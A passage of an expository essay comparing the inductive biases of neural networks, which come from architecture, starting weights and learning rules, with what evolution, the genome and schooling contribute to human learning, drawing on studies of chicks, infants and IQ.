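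*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that data and a good prior may determine an answer that no learner could work out in time. For example, a map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but trying all the routes would take longer than the universe will last. According to the essay, intelligent systems get around this by storing and reusing patterns they have already found.

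### What the architecture assumes

Developers start a network from random weights, but it can still have a prior, because somebody has already chosen the design those weights fill in, and that design can carry strong assumptions.

A layer might turn one 32 by 32 grid of numbers, such as a small grey picture, into another grid of the same size. In a fully connected layer, each output number depends on every input number through a separate weight, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A 3 by 3 convolution has nine weights and uses the same nine everywhere on the grid. It computes each output number from the input number at the same position and its eight neighbours.

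The reduction comes from two assumptions. The first is that only neighbouring pixels matter, which leaves 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 weights. The second is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, which leaves nine. A fully connected layer could compute everything the convolution can by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the nine everywhere else, but the convolution rules out a vast number of other functions. A convolution that detects edges in the top left corner also detects them in the bottom right, whereas a fully connected layer has to learn to detect them in each place separately.

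Convolutions dominated computer vision for years. According to *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, transformers, which assume less about images, have largely replaced them, and there is evidence that transformers develop some of the same structures during training. With enough images, a network can learn what its designers would otherwise have to build in.

### What random weights already favour

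Fully connected networks have no built-in assumptions about which inputs are neighbours, but they still have an inductive bias before training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random sets of weights and recorded which function each set produced.

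Some functions came up again and again, although the chance of getting any function twice would be less than one in a billion billion if all were equally likely. A curve fitted to the counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89, and the probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs. Larger networks applied to photographs showed the same tendency.

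This suggested an explanation for a long-standing puzzle. Networks often have far more weights than training examples and could fit the examples in countless ways that fail on new cases, yet they tend to find ways that work. This is less surprising if most settings of the weights express simple functions and the world is fairly simple. But the evidence was correlational, because nobody could weaken the bias very much to see whether performance suffered.

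In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, instead of the more common ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. With tanh, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias towards simple functions, without any other change to the network. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set.

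Networks with a strong bias made far fewer errors than networks with a weaker one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Mingard and colleagues also simulated a learner with no bias, which picked at random from the functions that fitted the training set and did no better than chance. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also got worse when the starting weights came from a wider range.

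A moderate change in the bias matters so much because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the network with the strong bias, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels this growth, so the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one. In the network with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but there are so many complex functions that the network nearly always produced one of them.

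In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared untrained networks and found that the bias depends on a few popular components, including ReLU, connections that let a layer's input bypass the layer, and a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. Other components, or larger weights, push networks towards complex functions. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between smooth and jagged functions, which is probably the closest thing to Turing's blank notebook that anyone has tested. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless because it had nothing to guide it between the training examples.

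Language models start with a bias too. Goldblum and colleagues generated short sequences with an untrained, randomly initialised version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Simple sequences, such as one symbol repeated ten times, were exponentially more common than complex ones. Trained language models are known for repeating themselves, and this tendency does not seem to come only from their training text.

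### When simplicity is the wrong bet

A preference for simple functions can also do harm. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best activation function to replace ReLU on more than 20 data sets. For image recognition, the search improved results very little and found functions close to those already in common use. In tables of data, however, a small change in the input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, an older method. On 16 such data sets, replacing ReLU closed the gap with decision trees.

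One explanation for an untrained network's preferences is that researchers arrived by trial and error at components that suit popular tasks. In effect, they have been carrying out Turing's search for a good child machine. Nobody trained these preferences into the network, but they still came from researchers' experience with data.

The same approach works on language models. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small transformers on text, computer code and mathematics. They tuned the functions inside a network to one data set, froze them, and used them in a new network with random weights, so only 128 numbers carried over. These new networks did better than standard ones on all seven data sets. Functions tuned on ordinary language mostly helped with code as well, but functions tuned on mathematics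 made networks worse at both language and code.

The no-free-lunch theorem may therefore matter more in practice than Goldblum and colleagues allow. A standard transformer learns many subjects well, but for each subject there seems to be a slightly different network that would learn it better from the same data. The models had at most 120 million weights, so it is not known whether this advantage also holds for larger models.

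### Untrained networks at work

Photographs offer a direct test of how much an architecture contributes. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, restored damaged pictures with a convolutional network that had never seen another picture. They gave the network a fixed block of random noise as input and random starting weights, about two million of them. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights until the output resembled the damaged picture:

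minimise over θ: ‖ f(z; θ) − x₀ ‖²

Here z is the noise, x₀ the damaged picture and f the network. A perfect fit would reproduce the damage, but the network fits natural shapes and textures much faster than it fits noise, so if the process stops early enough, the output is a cleaner version of the picture.

The method can also enlarge pictures, by requiring the network's output to match the small original when shrunk. Ulyanov and colleagues enlarged two standard sets of test pictures fourfold and measured quality in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of ten decibels means a tenfold drop in squared error.

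| Method | Pictures it learned from | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation, a standard formula | none | 28.43 | 26.05 |
| Network with random starting weights | only the one to enlarge | 29.90 | 27.00 |
| SRResNet, a trained network | a large collection | 32.10 | 28.53 |

The untrained network achieved about two-fifths of the trained network's improvement over the formula. The rest required training on other pictures. The method also cannot be expected to fill in a missing part of a face, because the architecture contains no information about faces.

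Later work has kept the idea and addressed its weaknesses. *On the Dataless Training of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the original method as slow and prone to overfitting, where the network eventually reproduces the noise too. Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, found that the best time to stop fitting the network differed even among four pictures of cats with the same amount of noise. They review methods that stop automatically, penalise noisy outputs or restrict the weights. Some variants now reconstruct medical scans better than methods trained on large datasets. Untrained networks are still used in science where training data are scarce. *Revolutionizing Diffusion MRI Microstructure Mapping via Global Inversion* (2026), for instance, uses them to map fine tissue structure from brain scans.

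Other researchers leave the random weights fixed and tune something else. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) used an evolutionary search to adjust how each unit responds to its input, while the connections stayed random. The networks performed well on control tasks, including a car-racing game. Teney and colleagues (2026) froze the inner layers of a transformer at their random starting values and trained only the parts that translate tokens into numbers and back. The model answered 22.3% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly with standard response functions in its units, and 39.5% with tuned ones. When fully trained, both versions scored about 87%.

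All of these networks need some fitting to do well, and the pictures, the units or the outer layers still have to supply information about the task. But the experiments show that a network's competence does not have to come entirely from trained connections.

### Architecture, starting weights and learning rule

A new network's biases can come from three sources, which are easy to confuse because every network has all of them. The architecture determines which functions the network can express and what share of the possible weight settings produces each one. The starting weights are one of those settings. The learning rule, which includes the loss as well as gradient descent, determines how training changes the weights from there.

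Teney and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of architecture from that of the starting weights. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks which start with a complex function also learn complex functions more easily, and concluded that the starting point was the cause. Teney and colleagues took an architecture that favours simple functions and started it from weights that expressed a complex one. Training still did not lead to complex solutions, so in this case the architecture was the common cause. The scale of the starting weights mattered a great deal in the tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues, but made almost no difference in their ReLU networks.

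The learning rule seems to contribute less to whether networks generalise at all. Goldblum and colleagues point to networks trained without gradient descent that still generalise well. Mingard and colleagues found that drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the examples produces much the same functions as gradient descent. But they think that gradient descent helps networks build useful internal features, and that much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases of this kind.

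Changing the training objective can change which rule a network learns from the same data. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, discuss networks that learn to turn statements into questions. "The boy who is smiling can swim" should become "Can the boy who is smiling swim?", but a network that only learns to move the first auxiliary verb to the front will produce "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" In early experiments, networks learned this kind of shortcut. In a later experiment with the same sentences but a more realistic training objective, the networks learned the rule based on sentence structure.

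Starting weights can also contain much more than a choice of scale. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* imagines an impossibly lucky random draw that gives a network exactly the weights of a fully trained language model. That network would have learned nothing, so everything it knew would count as inductive bias. The essay concludes that inductive bias and learned knowledge differ only in where they come from.

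Developers create a similar situation on purpose when they train a pretrained network further, since the starting weights for the new task come from training on trillions of tokens of text. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretraining can give a network entirely different inductive biases from those of a network trained from scratch, including some that let it learn rules from a few examples. On a new task, a pretrained transformer is a different learner from one with random weights, even if both have the same architecture and learning rule.

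## What evolution gives a human learner

People often defend neural networks by arguing that evolution pretrained humans before birth. For this to be true, newborns must start with more than a general ability to learn, and their genes must have enough room to encode the rest.

### What newborns can do

A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues from such cases that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from a clever learning method. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) adds the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

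In Zador's evolutionary explanation, a species born with 98% of its adult ability would outcompete an otherwise equal rival that is born with 50% and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species' young would survive that month, and they could breed sooner. Learning is useful when the world changes too fast for genes to keep up. For example, an animal that eats fruit may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

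People fit this pattern poorly. Zador calls them an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Most babies need about a year to walk. The case that humans inherit a great deal depends more on what infants expect than on what they can do. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have core knowledge, a small set of separate systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. For example, infants seem to expect an object to move as a connected whole, to continue to exist when it is hidden, and not to pass through other objects. Infants cannot report what they expect, so researchers time how long they look at different events. If an infant looks longer at a ball that appears to roll through a solid wall than at one that stops, the researchers conclude that the first event violated an expectation.

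Critics object that an infant may look longer at a scene only because it is less familiar or has more going on in it. They also point out that many infants in these experiments are several months old. A four-month-old who is awake ten hours a day has already had about 1,200 hours to learn how objects behave. Evidence from the first days of life, or from animals whose experience researchers can control, avoids this second problem. Zador cites findings that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them. Each monkey or child still has to learn which face belongs to whom, which Zador describes as experience filling in an innate scaffolding.

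### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

Nativists such as Spelke assume that a newborn sees too little, and too poorly, to learn about objects without innate help. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University tested this assumption on chicks, which can move around on their first day and survive without a parent. Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two display screens. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual shape on one of the screens, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object, becoming attached to it and staying close to it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other. The familiar object appeared from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of which the chick had never seen. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object.

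The chicks did well from all 12 viewpoints. This is hard because turning an object can change its image more than swapping it for another object does.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, then trained neural networks under simulated versions of the same rearing conditions. They rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual agent around in them and recorded 10,000 pictures from its point of view for each of the four conditions. Convolutional networks with random starting weights learned from these pictures alone, without labels. The researchers then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their outputs to tell the two objects apart. On viewpoints the classifier had not seen, networks trained with five learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, compared with 50% for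 guessing. Brains probably cannot send error signals back through all their layers, but networks that learned without doing this also matched the chicks.

The researchers also measured how much of this came from the architecture. Untrained networks with random weights scored 60.1% with 10 layers and 76.1% with 34. The best learning method raised the 10-layer network's score to 88.9% but added only 4.2 points to the 34-layer network's. Built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other, so we can't tell from a newborn's good performance how much is due to each.

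Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, ran the same comparison with transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. The transformers were trained to respond similarly to views within 300 milliseconds of each other. After training on 80,000 pictures, all but the smallest matched or beat the chicks, although a convolutional network with a similar learning objective outscored these transformers by 7.3 points. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a general learning mechanism with no knowledge of objects or space is enough for this kind of recognition.

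They also question whether a chick learns from little data. If its visual system learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds and it sleeps half the time, it takes in about 430,000 images on its first day and about 3 million in the week of rearing. Each transformer went through its 80,000 pictures 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. These numbers are roughly comparable, but the estimate for the chick assumes how often brains learn, and the experiments did not match the number of images.

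The comparison has weaker points. The classifier received labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges, whereas each chick received no labels and had seen only one object from one range. When the classifier learned from only one range, scores fell but stayed well above chance, and the transformers still did about as well as the chicks. A version trained without labels also beat chance. The networks also received their pictures passively, whereas a chick chooses where to go and what to look at. A chick has an innate reason to care which object is which, and the experimenters had to supply a substitute for the networks.

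Chicks' inherited abilities depend on the right kind of visual experience. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* (2024), chicks raised with an object that had surfaces learned to recognise it, but chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects did not. Chicks also need to see objects move slowly and smoothly, and if an object moves too fast, their memory of its shape is distorted. If chicks inherited a finished concept of an object, they should not depend so much on what they see first. These results suggest that evolution gave chicks a way of learning suited to how objects normally look and move.

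*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) extends the comparison between humans and neural networks to experience before birth. Some abilities that look innate in a newborn may therefore come from very early learning rather than directly from genes.

### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position can hold any of four bases, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the whole genome were instructions for the brain, it would have one bit for about every 16,000 synapses.

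Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons, so a wiring diagram would need log₂(10¹¹), or about 37, bits per synapse to specify which neuron it connects to. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador rounds this shortfall up to at least six orders of magnitude. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which considers only the cortex, puts the shortfall at five to six orders of magnitude.

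A small animal's genome can be large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold around 200 million bits, enough for more than 2,000 copies of the table. The wiring is nearly the same from worm to worm.

The main objection to treating evolution as pretraining for people is that the genome is too small to store the weights pretraining would produce. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), comparing the genome with leading models whose weights take up terabytes. He gives the size of the genome as 3 gigabytes, which is about four times too high at 2 bits per base pair, so the correct figure strengthens the objection. At 16 bits per weight, the whole genome could store about 390 million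 weights, or a little over 1% of the number in the larger Olmo 3 model. Patel concludes that evolution found good settings and loss functions, and that the equivalent of training the weights happens within a person's life.

A short description can still impose a strong bias, as when a convolution replaces a million separate weights with nine. Zador's simplest example is the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which can wire a grid of any size. Many synapses may also be redundant, in which case counting them overestimates how much information a working brain needs.

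But only things that follow from a rule can be shortened in this way. Zador also gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction is short and specifies a remarkable network, but finding the weights still requires all the training. Similarly, a genome might contain a compact rule that makes children attend to speech, but it could not contain the vocabulary of English. The calculation therefore rules out inheriting weights like a language model's, but not inheriting something that makes those weights much easier to learn.

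### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Anything useful that evolution discovers has to pass through the genome to reach the next generation, so in a large brain it has to take the form of general wiring rules. When engineers reuse a pretrained network, by contrast, they usually copy all or most of its weights. Zador suspects that the bottleneck is an advantage, because rules that survive it are more likely to work in new circumstances. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, so a larger human genome would have been possible.

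Shuvaev and colleagues built a version of the bottleneck for artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, received the labels of two neurons and returned the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, starting from random weights, and then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They used its imperfect copy as the large network's next starting point and repeated the cycle, 500 times for the simplest task. The table gives the large networks' scores on images they had not seen, before and after ordinary training. A network with random weights would score about 10%.

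| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score at the start | Score when trained normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with 3.3 million weights played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start, even after about 3,500-fold compression. Competence at birth therefore does not require a complete list of connections. This is still far less than the 600,000-fold compression for the brain, but Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should compress larger networks more, because the length of the labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

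The inherited weights did not make the networks learn faster. On photographs, networks with these weights started at a higher level but then followed the same learning curve as networks with random weights. The results for transfer to other tasks were mixed. For reading house numbers, compressed weights from training on photographs helped as much as the full set, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. When the researchers passed on only the first two layers, the compressed version helped more than the original. But weights from handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits. A simulated cheetah that had learned to run adapted to 50% stronger gravity sooner with compressed weights. Without compression, it had often learned to tumble or slide along on its back, and these movements did not work well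 under the stronger gravity.

The researchers trained the small network to copy what the large one had learned, as if parents could pass on their education in their genes. They acknowledge that biological evolution doesn't work this way, but argue that the net effect is similar and much faster to compute. Each small network encoded one task, chosen in advance, so these results fit a spider's ability to build a web better than a person's ability to take up new tasks.

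Later work varies the design. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the small network gives a range of probable values for each connection and the actual value is drawn at random, which is closer to how brains develop. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), a small network generates only the connections between identical modules of a larger one. The larger network has to output, for example, whether the last n digits of a stream of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones, for every n up to 40. With modules of 80 neurons, that takes 38 sets of 6,400 connections, or 243,200 weights. The small network generated these connections using far fewer trained numbers, and this total hardly grew as the task got harder. When the modules had fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks also withstood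 random damage to their connections better. But these are toy memory tasks in which the digits arrive one at a time with no other input.

### What evolution may have set

Even if the genome cannot hold trained weights, it can still influence learning in several ways. It might specify the wiring between broad types of cell, which takes less information because there are far fewer types than cells. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used an evolutionary search to set the probability of connection between cell types. Networks wired with these probabilities could control movement before any learning. Rats seem to inherit something similar for navigation. When pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus begin to respond to particular places, although which places depends on the surroundings.

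Evolution may also have set the learning rules, which determine how experience changes a connection. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) searches for such rules that are compact enough to pass through an information bottleneck. The timing of learning may be inherited too. A chick imprints during a limited period early in life, and Wood waited for that period to end before starting the tests.

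Drives and reward signals would take up especially little space. The loss that trains a language model fits on one line, yet everything the model learns in pretraining depends on it. According to Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks evolution's loss functions were a more significant discovery than its other settings. If Marblestone is right, copying the brain's learning algorithm without its rewards would leave out much of what makes people learn so well. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks innate rewards are important for a different reason. In his account, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum are learning algorithms with no pretraining, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain fixed circuits for drives and for reflexes such as vomiting. The drives shape what people come to want, and most of their competence comes from the learning algorithms. A machine with very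 different drives could then be as capable as a person.

The remaining candidate is the starting state. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) models evolution as a search for good starting weights. In each generation, a population of networks trains on the task for a while, and the networks that do best after training become parents. Their offspring inherit the weights the parents had before training, with random noise added. Nothing a parent learned is passed on, so the search favours networks that learn well, whether or not they start well.

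On one task, a network had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks still did badly before training, but they mastered the task in only 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. This is almost the reverse of what Shuvaev and colleagues found, probably because their method rewards good starting weights and this one rewards good results after training. Faster learning is more relevant to the per-task argument. However, with 100 networks per generation and 100 passes each, the search used about 40 million passes to save each later learner around 1,450.

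The journal eLife published the work in August 2026 as a reviewed preprint, and its editors called the evidence useful but incomplete. One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that train a little, receive some noise and train again, because without it we can't tell how much selection contributes. The same reviewer found it implausible that offspring inherit a full set of weights, which the genome has no room to store. Another pointed out that the method closely resembles earlier ones, going back to work by Hinton and Nowlan in 1987. The networks also evolved on the same task they later learned. An experiment closer to human evolution would evolve them on many tasks and then test them on one that none of their ancestors had met.

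Grimmer (2026), in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground for Nativism and Empiricism*, proposes a framework for experiments of this kind. Genes set both a network's starting weights and its learning algorithm. Grimmer imagines young birds that face a series of N predators. If a bird fails to identify one, it dies with probability ε. When fₙ is its chance of failing at predator n, its chance of surviving childhood is

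S = (1 − εf₁)(1 − εf₂) … (1 − εf_N)

Suppose ε, the chance that a mistake is fatal, is 1% and there are 100 predators. A slow learner that makes 50 mistakes has a 60% chance of surviving, and a fast learner that makes 10 has a 90% chance, even if both end up equally skilled. Selection therefore favours doing well throughout childhood. Grimmer shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, a line of descent increases the logarithm of S through a noisy version of the gradient method that developers use to train networks. The gradient has one part for changes to the starting weights and another for changes to the learning algorithm.

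Whether evolution produces innate knowledge or a better general learner would then depend on the environment. If every generation of birds meets the same predators, being born able to recognise them is an advantage. If the predators keep changing, genes can still supply something useful to every generation, such as edge detection, but each bird has to learn the rest. Grimmer objects that in ordinary training people settle this question in advance, by starting from random weights and choosing the learning algorithm. Under the proposal, the answer would depend on the simulated environment, but so far the proposal is a mathematical derivation without experimental results.

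Grimmer also estimates how many words have been available to evolution. A chain of parents and children that heard 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words, more than the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. These totals overstate evolution's advantage, because a language model can adjust its weights after every batch of text, whereas the words people heard could affect the genome only through who survived and how many children they had.

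### A bias for following instructions

People can often learn a new kind of task quickly because somebody tells them how to do it. In *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, Kumar (2026) suggests that this ability comes from an evolved, inborn tendency to treat language as a guide to action. This tendency would play the same role in people as supervised fine-tuning on instructions does in a language model.

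Much of Kumar's evidence comes from comparing people with other animals. Adults can often apply an arbitrary new rule correctly on the first try after hearing it, while macaques need many rounds of practice to learn even simple associations. The bonobo Kanzi could carry out dozens of spoken requests, such as putting a ball on some pine needles, but only about as well as a toddler. When an adult demonstrated a simple task with some pointless steps, children copied every step, while chimpanzees skipped the pointless ones. Infants seem to pay special attention to signs that somebody is teaching them, including the tone of voice adults use with babies.

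Dogs offer some evidence that selection can produce a bias of this sort. They follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, and puppies follow it better than wolf pups of a similar age. Kumar also cites brain scans in which the prefrontal cortex represents a new task before the person has practised it, and notes that one prefrontal area is unusually large in humans.

None of this shows that the bias is innate. The adults who follow a new rule at once have spent years using language, and usually years at school, where they follow instructions for much of the day. Copying pointless steps is imitation and does not require language. Pointing is a much simpler signal than a sentence that combines familiar words into a task nobody has done before. Kumar accepts that dogs cannot follow instructions of that kind. A large prefrontal area might help with many things besides instructions.

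Kumar presents no new data but predicts that disrupting the prefrontal cortex while a person hears an instruction should interfere with new tasks and spare practised ones. The tendency should also appear early in childhood. This second prediction would be more informative if researchers could separate age from experience with language, because both Kumar and people who think that children learn the ability would expect it to grow along with language. Language models acquire the tendency from examples, so learning is at least a possible explanation.

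## What childhood and schooling add to general ability

Most adults who can follow a new instruction at once have spent about 12 years at school. If school makes people better at tasks that no teacher covered, these adults have already had a lot of relevant training when they face a new task. Otherwise, school teaches only its own content, and the ability to take up new tasks must come from somewhere else.

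### Does school raise intelligence?

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but this alone is weak evidence that schooling raises scores, because children who score well early tend to stay at school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines 28 studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency. The studies cover 615,812 people and provide 142 estimates of how an extra year of education affects test scores.

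The studies use three designs. Some compare people who had similar test scores when young but then got different amounts of education. Others use changes in the law. In the 1960s, for example, Norway extended compulsory schooling by two years, but its municipalities made the change at different times. Young men who had to stay at school longer scored about 3.7 points higher per extra year on an intelligence test for military service. The remaining studies use the birthday cutoff for starting school. A child born just before the cutoff starts a year earlier than a child born just after it, although they are almost the same age.

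The table gives the average gains on the usual IQ scale, where the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15.

| Design | People | Mean age at the later test | Gain per year of education | Gain after correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar early scores | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Change in the law | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Birthday cutoff | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 points | 4.2 points |

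The largest estimate comes from children who were still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that had checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood. Many of those tests also covered things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, and the gain on these was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the others. The smallest estimate may be too high because early tests measure ability with some error. Among people with the same early score, those who went on to university were probably a little more able than their score suggested, so they would do better later even if university had taught them nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the benefit of higher education shrinks once the analysis allows for this error.

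The law-change studies are probably the best guide, although they cover only people who would otherwise have left school early. If each of 12 school years added 2 points, the total would be 24, a very large difference. But nobody has tested whether the gains add up this way, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suspect that they level off.

### General ability or a collection of skills

The gains extend beyond school knowledge. In the law-change studies, scores on tests of fluid intelligence, which cover skills such as reasoning, memory and speed, rose by 2.3 points for each extra year of schooling. But pupils could improve on each test separately without becoming more able in general.

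Psychologists study this question with g, a statistical factor that captures how far people who do well on one mental test also do well on others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) used data on 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at the age of 11. At about 70 they took ten more tests. If education raises g, it should raise all ten scores, each in proportion to how closely that score is related to g. The data better fitted a model in which education had no effect on g but raised seven of the scores separately, most of all the score for remembering a story. In that model, education made no difference to the other three scores, which included repeating digits backwards. Earlier work on the same people had found no link between education and reaction time.

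The Scottish result shows what remains of schooling's effects after half a century, so it would not reveal a rise in g that faded during adulthood. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. A year of school raised their scores by 0.22 standard deviations on tests of knowledge and by 0.14 on both reasoning and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Their g scores rose by about as much as their reasoning scores. This does not contradict the Scottish result, because a g score is calculated from the separate tests and rises when enough of those scores rise, whatever the cause. Judd and colleagues did not test whether a model with separate effects would fit better.

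School might improve reasoning without teaching it. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge gives people better strategies, and that school on average demands more reasoning and memory than work or unemployment. PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* describes a 2025 study that links differences in IQ between identical twins raised apart to differences in their education. These twins share their genes, but they were not randomly assigned to schools.

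The per-task argument does not really depend on whether school raises g. If school improves seven separate skills and most new tasks use some of them, school still prepares people for tasks outside the curriculum. The evidence that it does this is good, though the estimated effect of a single year of school is small.

### Following an arbitrary rule

School also seems to train the ability to follow instructions. *School changes minds* (2026) combines 12 studies of executive functions, which include working memory, resisting impulses and switching between rules. The studies covered ages from about four and a half to nine and compared children of the same age in different school years. Those in the higher year did better by 0.24 standard deviations. Petrova (2025) reports in *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation* that the researchers think the reason is practice,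 since pupils spend hundreds of hours a year sitting still, waiting their turn and remembering what the teacher asked for.

The children in these comparisons all live in societies with schools. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, gave the standard tests to 64 children in the Kunene region, on the border between Namibia and Angola, who had never been to school and did not live in an industrial society. They also tested 70 children from closely related communities there who did attend school, 76 British children, and 73 Tsimane children in Bolivia, whose teachers often did not speak their language.

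Each test asks a child to do a new and rather pointless task after a short explanation, so the results are relevant to how quickly people take up new tasks. In one, the child sorts cards by one rule, such as colour, and then has to sort the same cards by another, such as shape. Nearly all British children can switch by the age of five. Among children over ten, none of the British children and one of the 41 schooled Kunene children kept sorting by the old rule, compared with six of the 31 Tsimane children and seven of the 20 unschooled Kunene children.

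In another test, the children had to repeat a list of words. About 35% of the British children remembered more than four words, compared with 3% of the other children, although the British children were the youngest on average. When the children had to repeat the words in reverse order, 91% of the schooled Kunene group managed at least two. Most of those with little or no schooling could not, even after hearing the instructions and examples up to four times.

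Adults can have the same difficulty. Kroupin and colleagues cite earlier work with unschooled Kpelle farmers in Liberia, who received cards that differed in shape, colour and number. All of them could sort the cards one way, but 35% never found a second way and 84% never found a third, even with unlimited time and explanations.

These results don't show that the farmers or children cannot control their attention. They were competent in their own surroundings, and Kroupin and colleagues mention a study in which mostly unschooled adults did better than schooled Westerners on a less arbitrary test of flexible thinking. The groups also differed in more than schooling. The two Kunene groups are the most similar, but parents who send a child to school may differ from parents who do not, and Kroupin and colleagues say that the causal role of schooling still needs confirmation. Even so, the ability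 to follow a stranger's arbitrary rule on the spot, often given as an example of human generality, appears to depend partly on years of practice.

### White bears and distant planets

In *The Making of Mind*, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria describes a much older study of reasoning, which his team carried out on two expeditions to villages and nomad camps in Central Asia in the early 1930s. The team talked with people in tea houses and around campfires, and gradually introduced problems that resembled the riddles people there already knew.

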